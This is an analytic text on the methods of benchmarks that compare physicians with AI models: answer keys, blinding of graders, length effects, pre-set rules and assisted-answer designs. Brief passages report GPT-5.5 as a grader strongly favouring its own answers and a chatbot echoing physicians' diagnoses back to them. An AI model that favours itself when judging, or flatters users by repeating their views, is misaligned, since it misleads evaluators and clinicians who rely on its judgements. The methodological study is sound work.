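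Fox and colleagues explain the five changes by clinical context that the physician had missed in the fast first pass. One example was a cough that seemed minor until the physician considered it alongside signs in the calf that pointed to a pulmonary embolism. This is plausible, but anchoring would produce the same pattern. The physician also didn't reconsider the nine items where the two already agreed, so agreement could only rise. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have given the physician more time with all 24 items and no grades, or shown a false grade on some of them. Fox and colleagues report both the blind and the revised results, with the blind one first. Only the blind result would count as a physician baseline.

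### Why the key must come from someone else

A reader who never sees the model's outputs can still help set the reference answers. PubMedQA's often-quoted human score is an example. Each question comes from the title of a research article, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Two annotators answered each question, one after reading the article's full abstract and the other after reading the abstract without its conclusion. If they gave the same answer, it became the reference answer. If not, they discussed the question to try to agree on an answer, and dropped it if they couldn't.

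Jin and colleagues then compared each annotator's first answers with the agreed key on the 500 test questions. The annotator who saw the conclusions got 90.4 percent, and the one who didn't got 78.0. The abstract calls the second score "single human performance" and compares it with 68.1 percent for the best model at the time. The human score came from one M.D. candidate, not yet a physician, and was measured against a key that he or she helped to write.

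The published figures allow an estimate of how much this could have helped. Any question on which the annotators first agreed counts as correct for both, even if both were wrong. Suppose each discussion ended with one of the two original answers. Adding the two scores then counts the agreed questions twice and the others once, so

share agreed = 90.4 + 78.0 − 100 = 68.4 percent,

or 342 of the 500 questions. Of the other 158, the first annotator's answer prevailed on 110 and the second's on 48. If the key had been the first annotator's original answers, which the second could not influence, the second annotator would have scored 68.4 percent instead of 78.0.

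The 9.6-point difference comes from discussions that the second annotator won. The second annotator must have been right in some of them, so 68.4 isn't the true score either. But a score against a shared key can't show whether the annotator was right or just persuasive. The human lead over the 2019 model is therefore uncertain too, though the model's score would also change with a different key.

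Dropping the questions without agreement probably also raised the score, since these were likely the hardest. The annotators screened 2,173 titles, judged 1,082 answerable and kept 1,000, so they may have dropped up to 82 for lack of agreement. If all 82 counted as misses, a score of 78 percent would fall to about 72 percent.

Jin and colleagues call their human scores lower bounds because several people together usually do better than one. That is a fair point, but the shared key and the dropped questions inflate the scores. Jin and colleagues also estimate that as few as 1 percent of the key's answers might be wrong, which is half the product of the annotators' error rates (9.6 and 22.0 percent). However, those error rates come from the same key whose errors they are used to estimate. The multiplication also assumes that the annotators' mistakes were unrelated, although both read the same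 abstracts.

PubMedQA needed a third person who answered the questions but never discussed the answer key. If every available physician has to help set the key, researchers can score each one against a key that only the others set. PubMedQA's old human baseline still matters because the test is still in use. According to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), the public leaderboard is based on the same 500 questions.

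An automated system can benefit from the same arrangement. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a project that builds timelines from psychiatric patients' records, two clinicians reviewed the timelines to test an automated judge and to correct the reference data. The researchers then compared the judge with the corrected data. If the clinicians saw the judge's verdicts as they worked and failed to correct a wrong one, that error entered the reference data and counted in the judge's favour.

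### What a faulty key does

An answer key written independently of the readers can still be wrong. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, wrote 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, such as whether a patient still has a certain disease. Software generated the first answer key, and a physician made 54 corrections. Stinard, an emergency physician, then audited 241 records covering 120 of the questions and rated 44 percent of the reference answers fully correct, 19.5 percent in need of revision and 29.5 percent wrong.

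The main cause was that the software treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, when doctors who write this usually mean a chronic one. In eight questions, the software also attributed a relative's disease, usually cancer, to the patient.

Stinard audited his own test, but two outside physicians judged it more harshly than he did, finding 61 to 64 percent of the reference answers defective. The audit also covered some types of question much more heavily than others, but weighting its results by the mix of questions in the full test gives about 46 percent correct, so uneven sampling doesn't explain the low share of correct answers.

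Physicians in this project judged answers but did not take the test, so there is no physician baseline. If scoring had required a match with the key, even a faultless physician would have scored at most about 70 percent, because 29.5 percent of the key's answers were wrong. The model was right on 59 percent of the questions where the key was wrong, but on only 46 percent of those where the key was right. Stinard concludes that the errors in the key probably made the model look worse than it was.

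Wrong reference answers can also favour the model. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 reference answers are wrong. A physician who answers every question correctly scores 90. On the 10 questions with wrong reference answers, the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference eight times and the right answer twice. It answers 85 of the other 90 correctly. Its score is 85 + 8 = 93, so it appears to beat the physician by three points, although it answered 87 questions correctly and the physician answered all 100.

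More generally, let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the accuracy on items with sound keys, and *s* the share of wrong keys that the answers match. Then

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *es*.

For a faultless physician, *a* is 1 and *s* is 0, which leaves 1 − *e*. *s* determines whether the errors favour the model or the physician. It will be high for a model if a similar model wrote the key, or if the published key, including its errors, was in the training data. A physician who works from medical knowledge will match a wrong key only by making the same mistake.

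A reference written by clinicians can still be wrong. Fox and colleagues had language models compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with the transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of 10.7 per note in the larger of the two collections. In the August 14 sitting, the physician checked flagged defects in eight repaired notes and judged every defect real. With only eight notes checked, the true average may be lower than the models' count, but it would have to be much lower for the notes to be safe to use as an answer key.

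### Correcting a key without favouring one side

People usually discover faulty keys by reviewing the items the model got "wrong". If they stop there, they favour the model. In the example above, the key marks the model wrong on seven items. Checking only these seven reveals the two faulty keys where the model was right, but misses the eight where it repeated the key's error. After the correction the model still leads the physician by 95 points to 92, although the true scores are 87 for the model and 100 for the physician.

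Auditors should check every item on which the model's or the physician's answer differs from the key. This is enough to correct the gap between their scores, because fixing a wrong key that both had matched takes a point from each and leaves the gap unchanged. To correct the scores themselves, auditors also need to check a random sample of the items on which both matched the key. Mixing these in also keeps auditors from assuming that every item on the list has a problem.

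The answer key should be audited by people who did not take the test, and they should settle the key before seeing anyone's answers, if they see them at all. Stinard didn't know which version of the system had produced an answer, but rated the key and the answer in the same review, so a convincing answer could have made a correct key look doubtful. Once the auditors have settled the key, it should be used to score both the physician and the model. If they decide that an item has two defensible answers, either should be marked correct, or the item should be dropped for both the physician and the model.

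Stinard saved his corrections for a later version instead of rescoring the models, because rescoring would have meant changing the test after seeing the results. This keeps published scores comparable but leaves known errors in them. Reporting the scores under both the original and corrected answer keys would have avoided most of the problem, provided the original result remained clearly visible.

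### Fixing the rules before seeing the answers

The people who calculate the scores can also bias a comparison without changing any answers. Suppose a physician answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and leaves eight blank. The model scores 84 percent. If blanks count as errors, the model wins by four points. If the analyst excludes them, the physician scores 80 out of 92, or 87 percent, and appears to win by three. Both rules are defensible, and an analyst who has seen the answers may sincerely come to prefer the one that gives the more interesting result.

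Researchers should write down all their rules before anyone sees an answer, including those for partial credit, for physicians who drop out halfway and for when to stop recruiting. An analyst who checks the scores after each new physician and stops once the model is ahead will too often find a lead that arose by chance. Researchers can also label the two sets of answers X and Y, so that the analyst learns which came from the physicians only when the calculations are final.

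Stinard changed his main measure after the results were known. Originally, a program that looked for keywords put his system 39.5 points ahead of the same model working without the patient's records. Reviewers objected that he had built the system, the test and the answer key, so he switched to the judgements of the two outside physicians, counting an answer as correct only if both said so. The lead fell to 22.0 points. He discloses the change, which weakened his own result, but the size of the lead still depended heavily on how the answers were judged. One physician's judgements alone gave a lead of 30 points, and the other's gave a lead of two.

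In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues used editing software to remove lesions from scans and then asked AI models whether the lesions were there. They needed physicians to confirm that the lesions were gone. Under fixed rules, each physician worked alone, saw no labels, model outputs or answers from other readers, and knew only that the study concerned automatically edited images.

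Before examining any of the specialists' answers, the researchers set a standard for the edited images. For each of two editing tools, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of erased lesions that physicians still reported could not go above 10 percent. With 36 images per tool, a single reported lesion would fail the standard. They also planned to stop once two radiologists had read all 212 images or on January 10, 2027.

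The specialists still reported a lesion on 16 of the 36 images from one tool and 17 of the 36 from the other. These results fell far short of the standard, and the researchers report that it was not met. Without a written rule, they could easily have decided afterwards that success on more than half of the images was good enough.

They then looked only at the 20 images from the main tool on which the specialists had not reported a lesion. The nine commercial models they tested still reported one on these images 43.3 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 31.7 to 56.1. Their rule was that the finding would hold if the lower end was above 20 percent, but they wrote it after the first radiologist had finished and correctly label it post hoc. There are still reasons to take the result seriously. The 20 percent threshold came from an earlier round with trainee physicians, in which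 the models' result had failed to meet it. The specialist had answered "cannot tell" on five of the 20 images, and without those five the lower end is still 23.7 percent.

The plan has weaknesses as a safeguard. Gurram and colleagues kept it in their own public project repository instead of an independent registry, and they added rules between October 30 and November 26 as results came in. They also published interim results while other radiologists were still reading. A radiologist who reads the paper before finishing their own readings will learn how often the first radiologist reported a lesion and which answer would help the authors.

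## Hiding from graders whether an answer came from a physician or a model

Free-text answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, need a grader's judgement, and knowing who wrote an answer can sway that judgement. A grader who knows a model wrote the answer may look harder for mistakes, or may excuse a gap that would seem careless in a physician's answer.

Hiding an answer's source from graders is separate from hiding the answer key from the physicians who answer, and either can fail on its own. Physicians may answer without any hint of the key, but a grader who admires AI and knows which answers came from the model may still give those answers higher marks. Graders often need the key, but a physician who sees it before answering is no longer being tested.

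### How graders recognise the source

Graders can still recognise a model's answer after names are removed. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with the drug information service of a German university hospital on 70 real questions, nearly all from doctors. They deleted any sentence in which the chatbot identified itself, put the two answers in random order and labelled them A and B. Two of the three graders still recognised the chatbot's answer all 70 times, and the third did so 69 times. Length alone was a strong clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had a median of 77.

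The graders preferred the physicians' answer in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their graders were in effect unblinded, and that people tend to mark down medical advice they believe comes from AI. Bias can't fully explain the preference, because ChatGPT made some serious errors, such as describing tazobactam, part of a common antibiotic combination, as a sedative. But few clinical pharmacologists would make an error like that, so graders can correctly guess the source from an answer's quality as well as its style.

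Graders can usually identify the source of only some answers. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a study of radiation oncology questions, physicians identified the source of 78 percent of clinicians' answers and 72 percent of the model's. Longer clinician answers were harder to recognise. Occasionally a model's answer states that an AI wrote it. *MedBot vs RealDoc* dropped four such answers, but deleting the statement from each would have kept the questions in the test.

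Each of the common clues has a remedy, and each remedy removes something that might matter.

| Clue | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Give both sides the same word limit, or cut answers afterwards | Useful warnings may disappear |
| Headings and bullet points | Put every answer into a common template | Graders can't judge how well the author organised it |
| Citations | Show the text only | Graders can't check the sources |
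| Typing errors and abbreviations | Correct the spelling and write abbreviations out | The correction may repair a wrong drug name or a real ambiguity |
| Tone | Have a model rewrite every answer in one style | Graders can't judge tone, and the meaning may change |

Hiding the source this way removes little of value from a ranked list of diagnoses but a great deal from a reply to a worried parent, because tone and clarity are part of what makes the reply good.

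Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) combined several of these remedies in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Google's chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 patients before their clinic appointments, and graders later compared its diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. For each patient, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, because AMIE's tended to be longer. A language model put all the plans into one template, and the researchers checked 270 of the processed outputs for changes in meaning. The graders then guessed the source correctly 59 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 49 to 69.

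Cutting AMIE's lists to the length of the clinicians' changed what the test measured. If a clinician listed three possibilities, AMIE lost credit for anything it ranked fourth or lower. AMIE's first seven suggestions included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, but its first three included it in only 73. The cut still seems reasonable, since anyone can catch more diagnoses by naming more. The graders found no significant difference between the lists, and rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. These clinicians are not an unaided baseline, however, because they received AMIE's interview and its suggested diagnoses before seeing the patient.

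*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* tested the effect of showing citations to graders. It compared AI products with each other, not with physicians, but graders might still recognise the source of an answer. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the graders to see only the text and the rest to see citations as well. They based their main result on the text-only group because a product's choice and style of citations can reveal which product wrote the answer. OpenEvidence, the specialised clinical tool, came out ahead in both groups, so the citations did not create its lead.

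The text-only graders still had to rate the quality of each answer's sources and how easily they could verify it, which is hard to do without citations. Showing only the text may not have hidden which product wrote each answer. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't. Account holders may have recognised the style, or they may have signed up because they liked that kind of answer. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although independent researchers analysed the results.

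### Longer answers can score higher even when blinding works

Length can also raise a score without revealing who wrote the answer, because a longer answer has room for more correct facts and a grader with a checklist will tick more items.

An early example is Google's Med-PaLM 2, which Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Physicians wrote answers to consumers' health questions with reference materials and no time limit. Other physicians compared answers to 1,066 questions side by side without knowing their source, and favoured the model on eight of nine criteria. Singhal and colleagues warn that the length of the model's answers may have improved its ratings. On a smaller set of 140 questions, its median answer was 794 characters long, compared with 337.5 for the physicians. The model did worse only on inaccurate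 or irrelevant content, a criterion where a longer answer is a disadvantage.

A similar pattern appears in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), a test of AI replies to patients who had left hospital. Blinded physicians scored the AI system's replies 16.1 percent higher than physicians' replies on completeness, but only 7.5 percent higher on accuracy. Favoring complete replies isn't necessarily a bias, since completeness matters in medical advice. But a busy physician who writes only three correct sentences may know everything in the model's three paragraphs.

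Comparing longer and shorter answers from the same source can show whether graders simply prefer length. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, longer answers mostly did not score higher. An extra 100 words in a chatbot answer was associated with only 0.07 more points for overall quality (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.21). The only clear association was in the clinicians' answers, which scored 0.24 points lower on empathy per extra 100 words. This is fairly good evidence against a simple preference for long answers in that study. It would be weaker if nearly all the chatbot's answers were longer than the clinicians', because comparisons within each source would then not cover the difference in length between the two.

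Researchers can also vary the length of answers deliberately. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers. One model's median length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters and the other's from 824 to 2,519, and both models' scores rose too. The paper used this relationship to adjust the scores of ten models for length. But a model told to write in detail also changes what it writes about, so the adjustment may remove credit for better content. The paper therefore presents the adjusted scores only as a check on its main results. The same adjustment would be harder to defend for physicians, because nobody measured how their scores change when they write more.

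In the point-of-care study, length mattered for accuracy ratings as well as completeness. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4 percent of its comparisons and had the worst accuracy ratings of the four systems. But all four systems, including GPT-5.5, won more often than they lost on accuracy when their answer was the longer one. Physicians who write short answers could face the same disadvantage. The simplest precaution is to tell physicians and models roughly how much to write and what graders will reward.

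### Diagnoses from a Boston emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the best-known recent comparison of physicians and models by blinded graders. It used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two attending physicians in internal medicine (fully qualified doctors who supervise trainees) and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed possible diagnoses at three points in a patient's care.

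At triage, the record contained little more than a nurse's note, the main complaint and vital signs such as blood pressure. After the emergency physician's evaluation, it also contained a history, examination findings and test results. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the admitting team had added its own notes. Readers and models worked only from the text.

An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the blinding procedure. Software extracted the diagnoses from each answer, and a language model expanded abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". Each list was then cut to at most five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of the processed lists with the originals and found one error, where the software had turned diagnoses into follow-up tests. This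 is reassuring, though with only 100 lists checked, the true error rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written each one. They had already read each patient's full record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They scored each list from 0 to 5, where a 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

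| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded in 51 cases, Physician 1 in 42 and Physician 2 in 38. By admission, when o1 and the physicians had much more information, its lead over Physician 1 had shrunk from nine cases to two. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two assessment points but not at the third, admission. Overall, o1 also outperformed GPT-4o.

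The graders gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists, or 54 percent. Their kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51, which Brodeur and colleagues call moderate. This kappa probably counts near misses as partial agreement, because with so few possible scores, exact agreement of 54 percent would normally produce a lower value. The graders settled their differences by discussion. If the blinding worked, their disagreements make the results less precise but don't favour the physicians or the model.

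### Did the blinding work?

The graders also guessed whether each list came from a person or an AI, or answered "can't tell". One grader guessed correctly 15.2 percent of the time and chose "can't tell" 83.6 percent of the time. The other guessed correctly 3.1 percent of the time and chose "can't tell" 94.4 percent of the time. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that blinding was successful.

The low percentages of correct guesses are easy to misread because the graders rarely guessed. If both figures for a grader share the same denominator, the first grader guessed on 16.4 percent of the lists (100 − 83.6) and was right in 93 percent of those guesses (15.2 / 16.4). With 911 lists, that is roughly 138 right guesses and 11 wrong ones, far too lopsided to be chance. The other grader was right in about 55 percent of guesses (3.1 / 5.6), close to a coin toss.

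A blinding index combines these figures into one number:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all judgements.

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. Zero means right and wrong guesses are equally common, as random guessing should produce here because half of the lists came from models. The first grader's index is 0.152 − 0.012 = 0.14, and the other's is 0.031 − 0.025 = 0.01.

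Clinical trials use a similar measure, the Bang index, calculated separately for each treatment group. As a rule of thumb, researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025, *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*). Both graders' scores fall in this range. But the paper also gives a made-up example much like the first grader's results, with 15 right answers, none wrong and 85 "don't know" in each group. The Bang index is 0.15, which counts as successful blinding, while an index that ignores the "don't know" answers is 1, the worst possible result. Leaving out the first grader's "can't tell" answers raises that grader's score from 0.14 to about 0.85.

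The choice depends on whether people who answer "can't tell" really don't know. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) report that 29 percent of patients at one site of a heart trial and 72 percent at another answered "I don't know" when asked which treatment they had received. They attribute the difference to how staff and patients interacted. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that people may also choose this answer to appear balanced. Both emergency department graders were authors of the study, so they had some reason to hope that the blinding would work.

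Petroff and colleagues recommend making everyone guess. If the first grader had no idea about the "can't tell" lists, forced guessing would have made the grader right on about 57 percent of all lists (the 15.2 percent already identified correctly plus half of the 83.6 percent marked "can't tell"). A much higher percentage would have shown that the grader had unreported hunches.

A pooled index can also hide poor blinding for one source. If the first grader's 138 correct guesses were spread evenly, that grader recognised about 15 percent of each source's lists. If they were all about o1, which wrote only 228 of the lists, the grader recognised 61 percent of o1's lists, and the index would still be 0.14.

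Even accurate guesses bias the comparison only if they change the scores. Suppose the first grader recognised about 12 of o1's 76 triage lists and 12 of Physician 1's. Favouritism would have had to move nine of those 24 lists across the line between 3 and 4 to create o1's whole lead over Physician 1. The other grader, who recognised almost none of the lists, would also have had to accept those changes when the two settled their differences. That is unlikely, but less so if the first grader recognised most of o1's lists, so the breakdown by source matters more than the overall index. A more direct test would compare the physicians and o1 using only the lists that both graders marked "can't tell", which make up at least 78 percent of the total.

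The earlier version of the paper gives the second grader's figures as 2.7 percent correct and 84.6 percent "can't tell", which would mean an index of −0.10. That version had only three more patients, far too few to explain the difference, so one of the two versions probably contains an error. Neither version has evidence that this grader could identify the source.

A strongly negative index means that graders guessed wrong much more often than right, which is not a sign of excellent blinding. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built CaBot, a system that writes diagnostic discussions in the style of the expert physicians published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave it examples to imitate and told it to avoid bullet points and concluding sections. Five physicians judged 31 pairs, each with one discussion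 by CaBot and one by an expert. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 judgements. With one judgement counted as "unsure", the index is (16 − 45) / 62 = −0.47.

The physicians could apparently tell the two kinds of text apart, but they mislabeled them. One praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and found "AI speech patterns" in the expert's text. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher. If they preferred text they believed was human, this mistake would have raised CaBot's ratings. But they may have liked its discussions first and then assumed that a person had written them, in which case the wrong guesses didn't affect the ratings. A blinding index can't distinguish these explanations, because graders judge quality and look for clues to the source in the same text. Asking a separate group to guess the source, without scoring anything, would at least keep the guessing from influencing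 the grades.

### Physicians' scores from an earlier study

Most of the other experiments in the *Science* paper compare o1-preview, an early version of o1, with historical controls, meaning physicians who took part in previous studies. Reusing their scores is much cheaper than recruiting new physicians, and it let Brodeur and colleagues compare the model with hundreds of physicians.

In one experiment, new graders used the earlier study's rubrics to score o1-preview's answers to five cases about patient management. The model's median score was 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for physicians using conventional resources. In another experiment, on six diagnostic cases, the corresponding scores were 97 and 74 percent.

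Blinding is impossible in this design because the new graders saw only the model's answers. Grading standards may also have changed between the studies. If the new graders scored the same answer eight points higher than the old ones did, those eight points would count as part of the model's lead. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it reflects only differences among cases and physicians.

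This matters less when the lead is large. After allowing for differences among cases and participants, Brodeur and colleagues estimate a lead of 48.4 points on the management cases (95 percent interval 38.3 to 58.5). More generous grading is unlikely to explain all of that. On the diagnostic cases they estimate a lead of 20.2 points, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 40.9, so even slightly more generous grading would weaken an already uncertain result.

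The problem largely disappears when answers don't need judging. In another experiment, 553 practitioners had already estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test, and the researchers compared their estimates and the model's with reference ranges. For free-text answers, researchers can mix a sample of the physicians' old answers with the model's new ones and have the same blinded graders score them all. If the old answers get roughly their original scores, the historical comparison is much more credible.

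### OpenAI's June 2026 comparison

OpenAI had a separate panel of physicians review 3,500 responses, some from models and others written by other physicians without AI, for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models across these criteria. The panel also found that the model's responses less often missed warning signs, ignored local healthcare conditions or failed to ask for needed information.

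The announcement doesn't mention whether the panel knew who had written each reply, whether anyone checked this, or how long the replies were. HealthBench Professional at least penalises very long answers. Without these details, it is hard to tell how much of the lead reflects better medical judgement. The finding about missed warning signs is more persuasive than a general rating because a missing warning is a specific fault that another physician can check, although a longer reply has more room to include such a warning.

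### When a model does the grading

Language models can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but hiding who wrote an answer doesn't make them impartial. In the point-of-care study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same anonymous pairs of answers that the physicians had judged. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the physicians had ranked it last on every criterion. It may have recognised its own style, or it may write the kind of answer it considers good. Either could favour a model over physicians if the grader is the same model or a closely related one.

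The correlation between each model's rankings and the physicians' is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. It averaged −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Combining the three models didn't help, and the average was −0.07. With only four systems to rank, one swapped pair changes the figure considerably. The models usually agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but that is easier than deciding whether a physician's answer is better than a model's.

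Model graders do better on narrow questions. Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to decide whether a list contained the correct diagnosis, and it agreed with physicians on 86 percent of 1,467 lists. Mistakes on the other 14 percent would have little effect on a comparison if they affected physicians and models equally. But if the grader missed correct diagnoses more often in doctors' shorthand than in models' answers, its mistakes could give a model a lead as large as o1's at triage. Researchers can check for this by having physicians regrade a random sample from each source and comparing the model grader's error rates.

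## The order of unaided and assisted answers

Many studies have physicians answer questions both alone and with a model's help. How well the difference between the two scores measures what the model adds depends on who answers which items and in what order.

### Three designs

In a sequential design, the physician answers an item unaided, then immediately sees the model's output and may revise the answer. The study estimates how much physicians improve on their first answers. Because the same physician answers the same item both times, differences in physician skill or question difficulty can't explain the gain. But the physician also gets more time and a second look at the question, and either could raise the score even without the model's output.

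In a crossover design, each physician answers the same items in two sessions, one with the model and one without. Usually half the physicians start with the model and half start alone, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. The study compares each physician's scores in the two conditions, and every answer is a fresh attempt instead of a revision. The main risk is carry-over, because physicians who start with the model may remember its answers when they work alone.

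Giving physicians different cases in each condition prevents them from relying on their memory of a case they have already answered. The revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised study in which 101 US physicians answered six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked, in varying order. Nobody saw a case twice, but habits can still carry over. A physician who has just read GPT-5.4's thorough advice on follow-up may write a fuller plan for the next case, even without help.

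In a parallel-group design, researchers randomly assign different physicians to work with or without the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 physicians GPT-4 and conventional resources, and another 25 conventional resources only. This design estimates the average effect of giving physicians access to the model. Each physician answers each item once, which rules out carry-over and a second look at the item, but one group may have stronger physicians by chance.

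Avoiding this problem takes many physicians. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) planned for 35 per group to detect a difference of 16 points, which matches the standard formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (24 / 16)² ≈ 35.

The 24 is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 361 physicians per group. If the same physicians worked in both conditions and their two scores correlated at 0.7, about 11 physicians in total would be enough to detect the 16-point difference. This smaller sample is the main reason researchers accept the weaknesses of the sequential and crossover designs.

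### Why the unaided answer comes first

When a physician answers the same question with and without the model, the unaided answer has to come first, because the physician can't forget the model's answer after seeing it. The software also has to lock the unaided answer before showing the model's. Otherwise, a physician who first picked eczema could change it to the model's correct answer, psoriasis, which would raise the baseline and make the gain from the model look smaller.

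Locking the unaided answer doesn't ensure that physicians try hard on it. If they know that help is coming, they may give a quick first answer and save their effort for the assisted one. That would make the model's help look more valuable and make physicians look worse in a direct comparison with the model.

A 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, offers some reassurance that physicians do not score much lower on their first answers when they expect AI help later. In one group, 43 physicians answered cases with conventional resources, knowing that they would then consult a customised GPT-4 chatbot. Their first answers averaged 75 percent. Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and scoring rules, and their control group, who would not be using AI, had a median score of 74 percent. The two studies used different physicians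 and graders, so this comparison could miss a loss of a few points.

A better check would be to have physicians answer each item unaided, then show them the model's output on a random half of the items and let them reconsider without it on the rest. Physicians wouldn't know in advance whether they would see the output, so they would have a reason to take every first answer seriously.

A physician's answer can also influence the model's. In the same trial, physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. Everett and colleagues had told the chatbot to analyse the case independently first, but in a sample of 29 cases its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the chatbot answered first on the same cases, that figure was 3 percent. The chatbot was therefore partly repeating the physicians' own opinions back to them. Researchers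 can prevent this by generating the model's answer before giving it the physician's.

### CORA's 736 decisions

The CORA study used a sequential design, in which physicians could revise each of their 16 answers after seeing the model's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that the 46 physicians came from 21 countries and answered questions about skin disease. Before revising an answer, they rated whether each passage CORA cited supported its choice. The whole session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

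That produced 736 pairs of answers (46 × 16):

| First answer | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians' score rose from a baseline of 521 out of 736 (70.8 percent) to a final 608 (82.6 percent). They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 answers, or 11.8 percentage points. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

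CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have done better by copying its answer every time. However, the comparison favours CORA because it could search a dermatology textbook and clinical guidelines, while the physicians were told to work from memory. The researchers also drew the questions only from the 45.5 percent of the original pool for which CORA rated the information it had found as sufficient.

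### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

The overall gain combines two kinds of behaviour, and the study measures each with a rate. The first, relative AI reliance, covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer:

110 / 171 = 64.3 percent.

Relative self-reliance covers decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer:

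31 / 48 = 64.6 percent.

Ideally, physicians would accept all of CORA's good advice and reject all of its bad advice. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second, and one who ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians in the study rejected about a third of the good advice and accepted about a third of the bad advice.

Both rates varied sharply with whether physicians thought the cited passages supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right, physicians switched to its answer in 93 of 121 decisions (76.9 percent) if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34.0 percent) if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 decisions (34.8 percent) if they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 (92.0 percent) if they thought none did.

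Citations may therefore make bad advice more convincing, for example when a passage covers the right disease but doesn't settle the question. But physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more favorably. If so, the ratings partly measure physicians' agreement with CORA rather than the cause of that agreement. The 34.8 percent figure also comes from 23 decisions, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 53 percent. The researchers propose settling the matter with an experiment that pairs both right and wrong answers with supportive passages, merely related ones, contradictory ones or none.

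### Would a second look have been enough?

The most serious objection to crediting CORA with the 11.8-point gain is that physicians might have improved simply by reconsidering their answers. The researchers grant that their design can't separate this effect from CORA's.

The counts still help to judge how much a second look could explain. To produce the same gain without help, physicians would have had to correct 87 of their 215 wrong answers, or 40 percent, and spoil none, which seems like a lot. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis 83 percent of the time, even after an exercise that made them list alternatives. When they changed it, they were as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Experienced doctors may be better at catching their own mistakes, but they would have to be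 much better than these students to produce the gain without help.

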